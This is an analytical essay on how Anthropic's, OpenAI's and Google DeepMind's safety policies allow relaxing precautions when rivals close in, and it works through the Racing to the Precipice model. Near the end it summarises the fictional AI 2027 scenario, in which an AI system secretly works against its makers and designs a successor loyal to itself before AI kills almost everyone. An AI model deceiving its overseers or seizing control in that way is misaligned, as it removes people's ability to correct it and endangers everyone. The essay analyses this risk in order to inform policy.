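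The judgment was close. METR, which had access to the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

If the models Anthropic expects are imminent, it has met half of the condition for being in the lead. The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's remark that American companies are a few months apart. The promise to delay therefore probably does not apply. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies.

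Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what development should follow. If they justify going ahead largely because other companies' AI is already dangerous, they need the approval of the board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. They must also describe how Anthropic's models and precautions compare with competitors' and how that affected the decision. Outside reviewers may criticise the reasoning in public but cannot block the decision.

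These checks would make a quiet retreat difficult. But Anthropic does not define "significant lead" or "soon", and the people who must interpret them run a company with a large financial interest in the answer. Before its shares began trading on 19 November, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Zinner adds that Anthropic redacted forecasts for its future models, so outsiders cannot fully check its view of its own progress.

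Anthropic has nevertheless chosen to wait when its policy did not clearly require it. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. That is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, close to the share he had suggested in 2025. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. The voluntary delay is encouraging, but Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.

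### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's rule about relaxing safeguards is more explicit, though it does not name China. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework sets safeguards for models with "High" or "Critical" ability in areas such as biology and cyberattack. OpenAI may lower them if another frontier developer releases a system with comparable abilities but without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or someone he appoints decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

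A rival can trigger this rule by reaching the level of ability at which OpenAI applies safeguards, even if it remains behind OpenAI. At the present gap, a Chinese developer could reach that level within a year of OpenAI, with the American lead unchanged. Users of an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards.

The reasoning behind the exception is sound for misuse. If a free model will explain how to carry out an attack, refusing the same request in ChatGPT prevents little harm. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because an escaped Chinese system would not make an escaped American one less dangerous. Each could do its own damage. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out using the exception for loss of control, provided that the people applying it recognize how that risk differs from misuse.

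Google DeepMind's policy is vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that some precautions benefit society much less if only one developer takes them, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It set no test for when others had fallen short and no condition for relaxing its own precautions. Its internal safety councils review the response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. The framework did not name China either.

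Each company can thus cite the others' caution, or lack of it, to justify its own decisions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Why a smaller lead means less care

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the logic behind such clauses in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds powerful AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

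Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its dislike of losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The rival can win only by cutting its safety level to just below *s* − Δ. It would then win an AI that is safe with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is what winning is worth to it. If it accepts defeat instead, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Cutting corners pays if:

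*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is at least *e*, without giving the rival a reason to cut corners. This is the paper's result when the teams' capabilities are public. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader chooses *s* = 0.4. The rival's payoff would be 0.2 if it accepted defeat and at most 0.2 if it cut corners, so cutting corners gains it nothing. With the same lead and *e* = 1, the highest such safety level is 0.2.

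| Lead (Δ) | Leader's safety level if *e* = 0.5 | Chance of disaster | Leader's safety level if *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 | 90% |

Halving the rival's dislike of losing (*e*) helps the leader as much as doubling the lead (Δ). This complicates Amodei's strategy, because export controls may increase the lead, but his public statement that the loser will be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines gives Beijing reason to dislike losing more. His offer to share the benefits of AI would reduce that dislike if Chinese leaders believed it.

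OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a careless rival gives little assurance under this model. A rival can overtake the leader only by choosing a lower safety level, so the leader is always the more careful of the two, even when the chance of disaster is 80%. The leader in the model gives up safety gradually as its lead shrinks. Anthropic instead promises to keep strong precautions until it no longer thinks its lead is significant, after which it would no longer be bound to delay.

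Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger tends to grow as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. Regular estimates from CAISI and Epoch AI bring the real contest closer to their public-information case, in which every team knows the others' capabilities. Governments need those estimates to set policy, but companies can also use them to see when a rival is close enough to worry about.

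The model leaves out a great deal:

- Teams choose a safety level once, whereas real developers can change course as a rival approaches.
- Precautions only slow a team down. In practice, unreliable models also cause delays, as OpenAI found when it paused training in 2026.
- The rival learns nothing from the leader, so distillation plays no part.
- Everyone agrees on the chance of disaster. A Chinese developer that thought the danger exaggerated would have more reason to cut corners than the formula allows.
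- Teams cannot make agreements or submit to a common law.

The numbers are therefore not forecasts, and nobody knows how to convert a seven-month lead into a value of Δ. The direction of the effect is more believable, and it does not depend on the rival's country. Anthropic's nearest rival is American, so Anthropic's Δ is a few months no matter how far behind the Chinese labs are.

### A fork at two months

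In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, an American company called OpenBrain uses an AI system, Agent-4, to do research. In October 2027, Agent-4 shows signs of working against its makers, while a Chinese project, DeepCent, is about two months behind. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has a different ending for each decision.

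In the "race" ending, the committee continues development because the evidence is inconclusive and China is close behind. OpenBrain fixes the visible problems, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, discovers its deception and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. The president forces other American companies to hand over much of their compute so that OpenBrain can slow down and still stay ahead. The United States later reaches a settlement with China, and humanity survives, but very few people hold power.

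The authors chose what would happen in each branch, so the story is not evidence that slowing down would work, and they did not present the slowdown as a recommendation. But it does show how little a company's own policy could do at that point. A two-month gap would probably not count as a significant lead under Anthropic's commitments. In the story, the committee can slow down only because the government takes compute from OpenBrain's domestic rivals, which increases Δ in Armstrong and his colleagues' terms. No company could take that compute itself.

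### What the plans leave unsaid

None of the three policies includes a plan for a developer that has fallen behind. If a company relaxed its safeguards to keep up and later regained its lead, none of the policies would commit it to restoring them. OpenAI would have to announce that it had lowered its requirements, and Anthropic would have to explain its reasoning in a risk report, but neither has said whether it would ask the government to step in, propose a joint halt or try to go faster. The policies also treat Chinese and American rivals alike, though the two would raise very different questions for the government.

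In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a bolder promise to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise might cover Anthropic or Google, but OpenAI would be unlikely to apply it to a Chinese laboratory, given its warnings about authoritarian AI. The Charter therefore probably does not cover the case that OpenAI and Anthropic both describe as the greatest danger.

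Anthropic's statements about coming second are hard to reconcile. According to a critic's list quoted in TheZvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic commented after the September 2026 White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads Amodei's November essay as allowing that a company in second place can still push its rivals towards safer practices. If the comment is right, Anthropic has a standing reason to put staying ahead before caution whenever a rival comes close, but if Amodei's concession is right, it could let a careful American rival pass and specify in its policy when it would.
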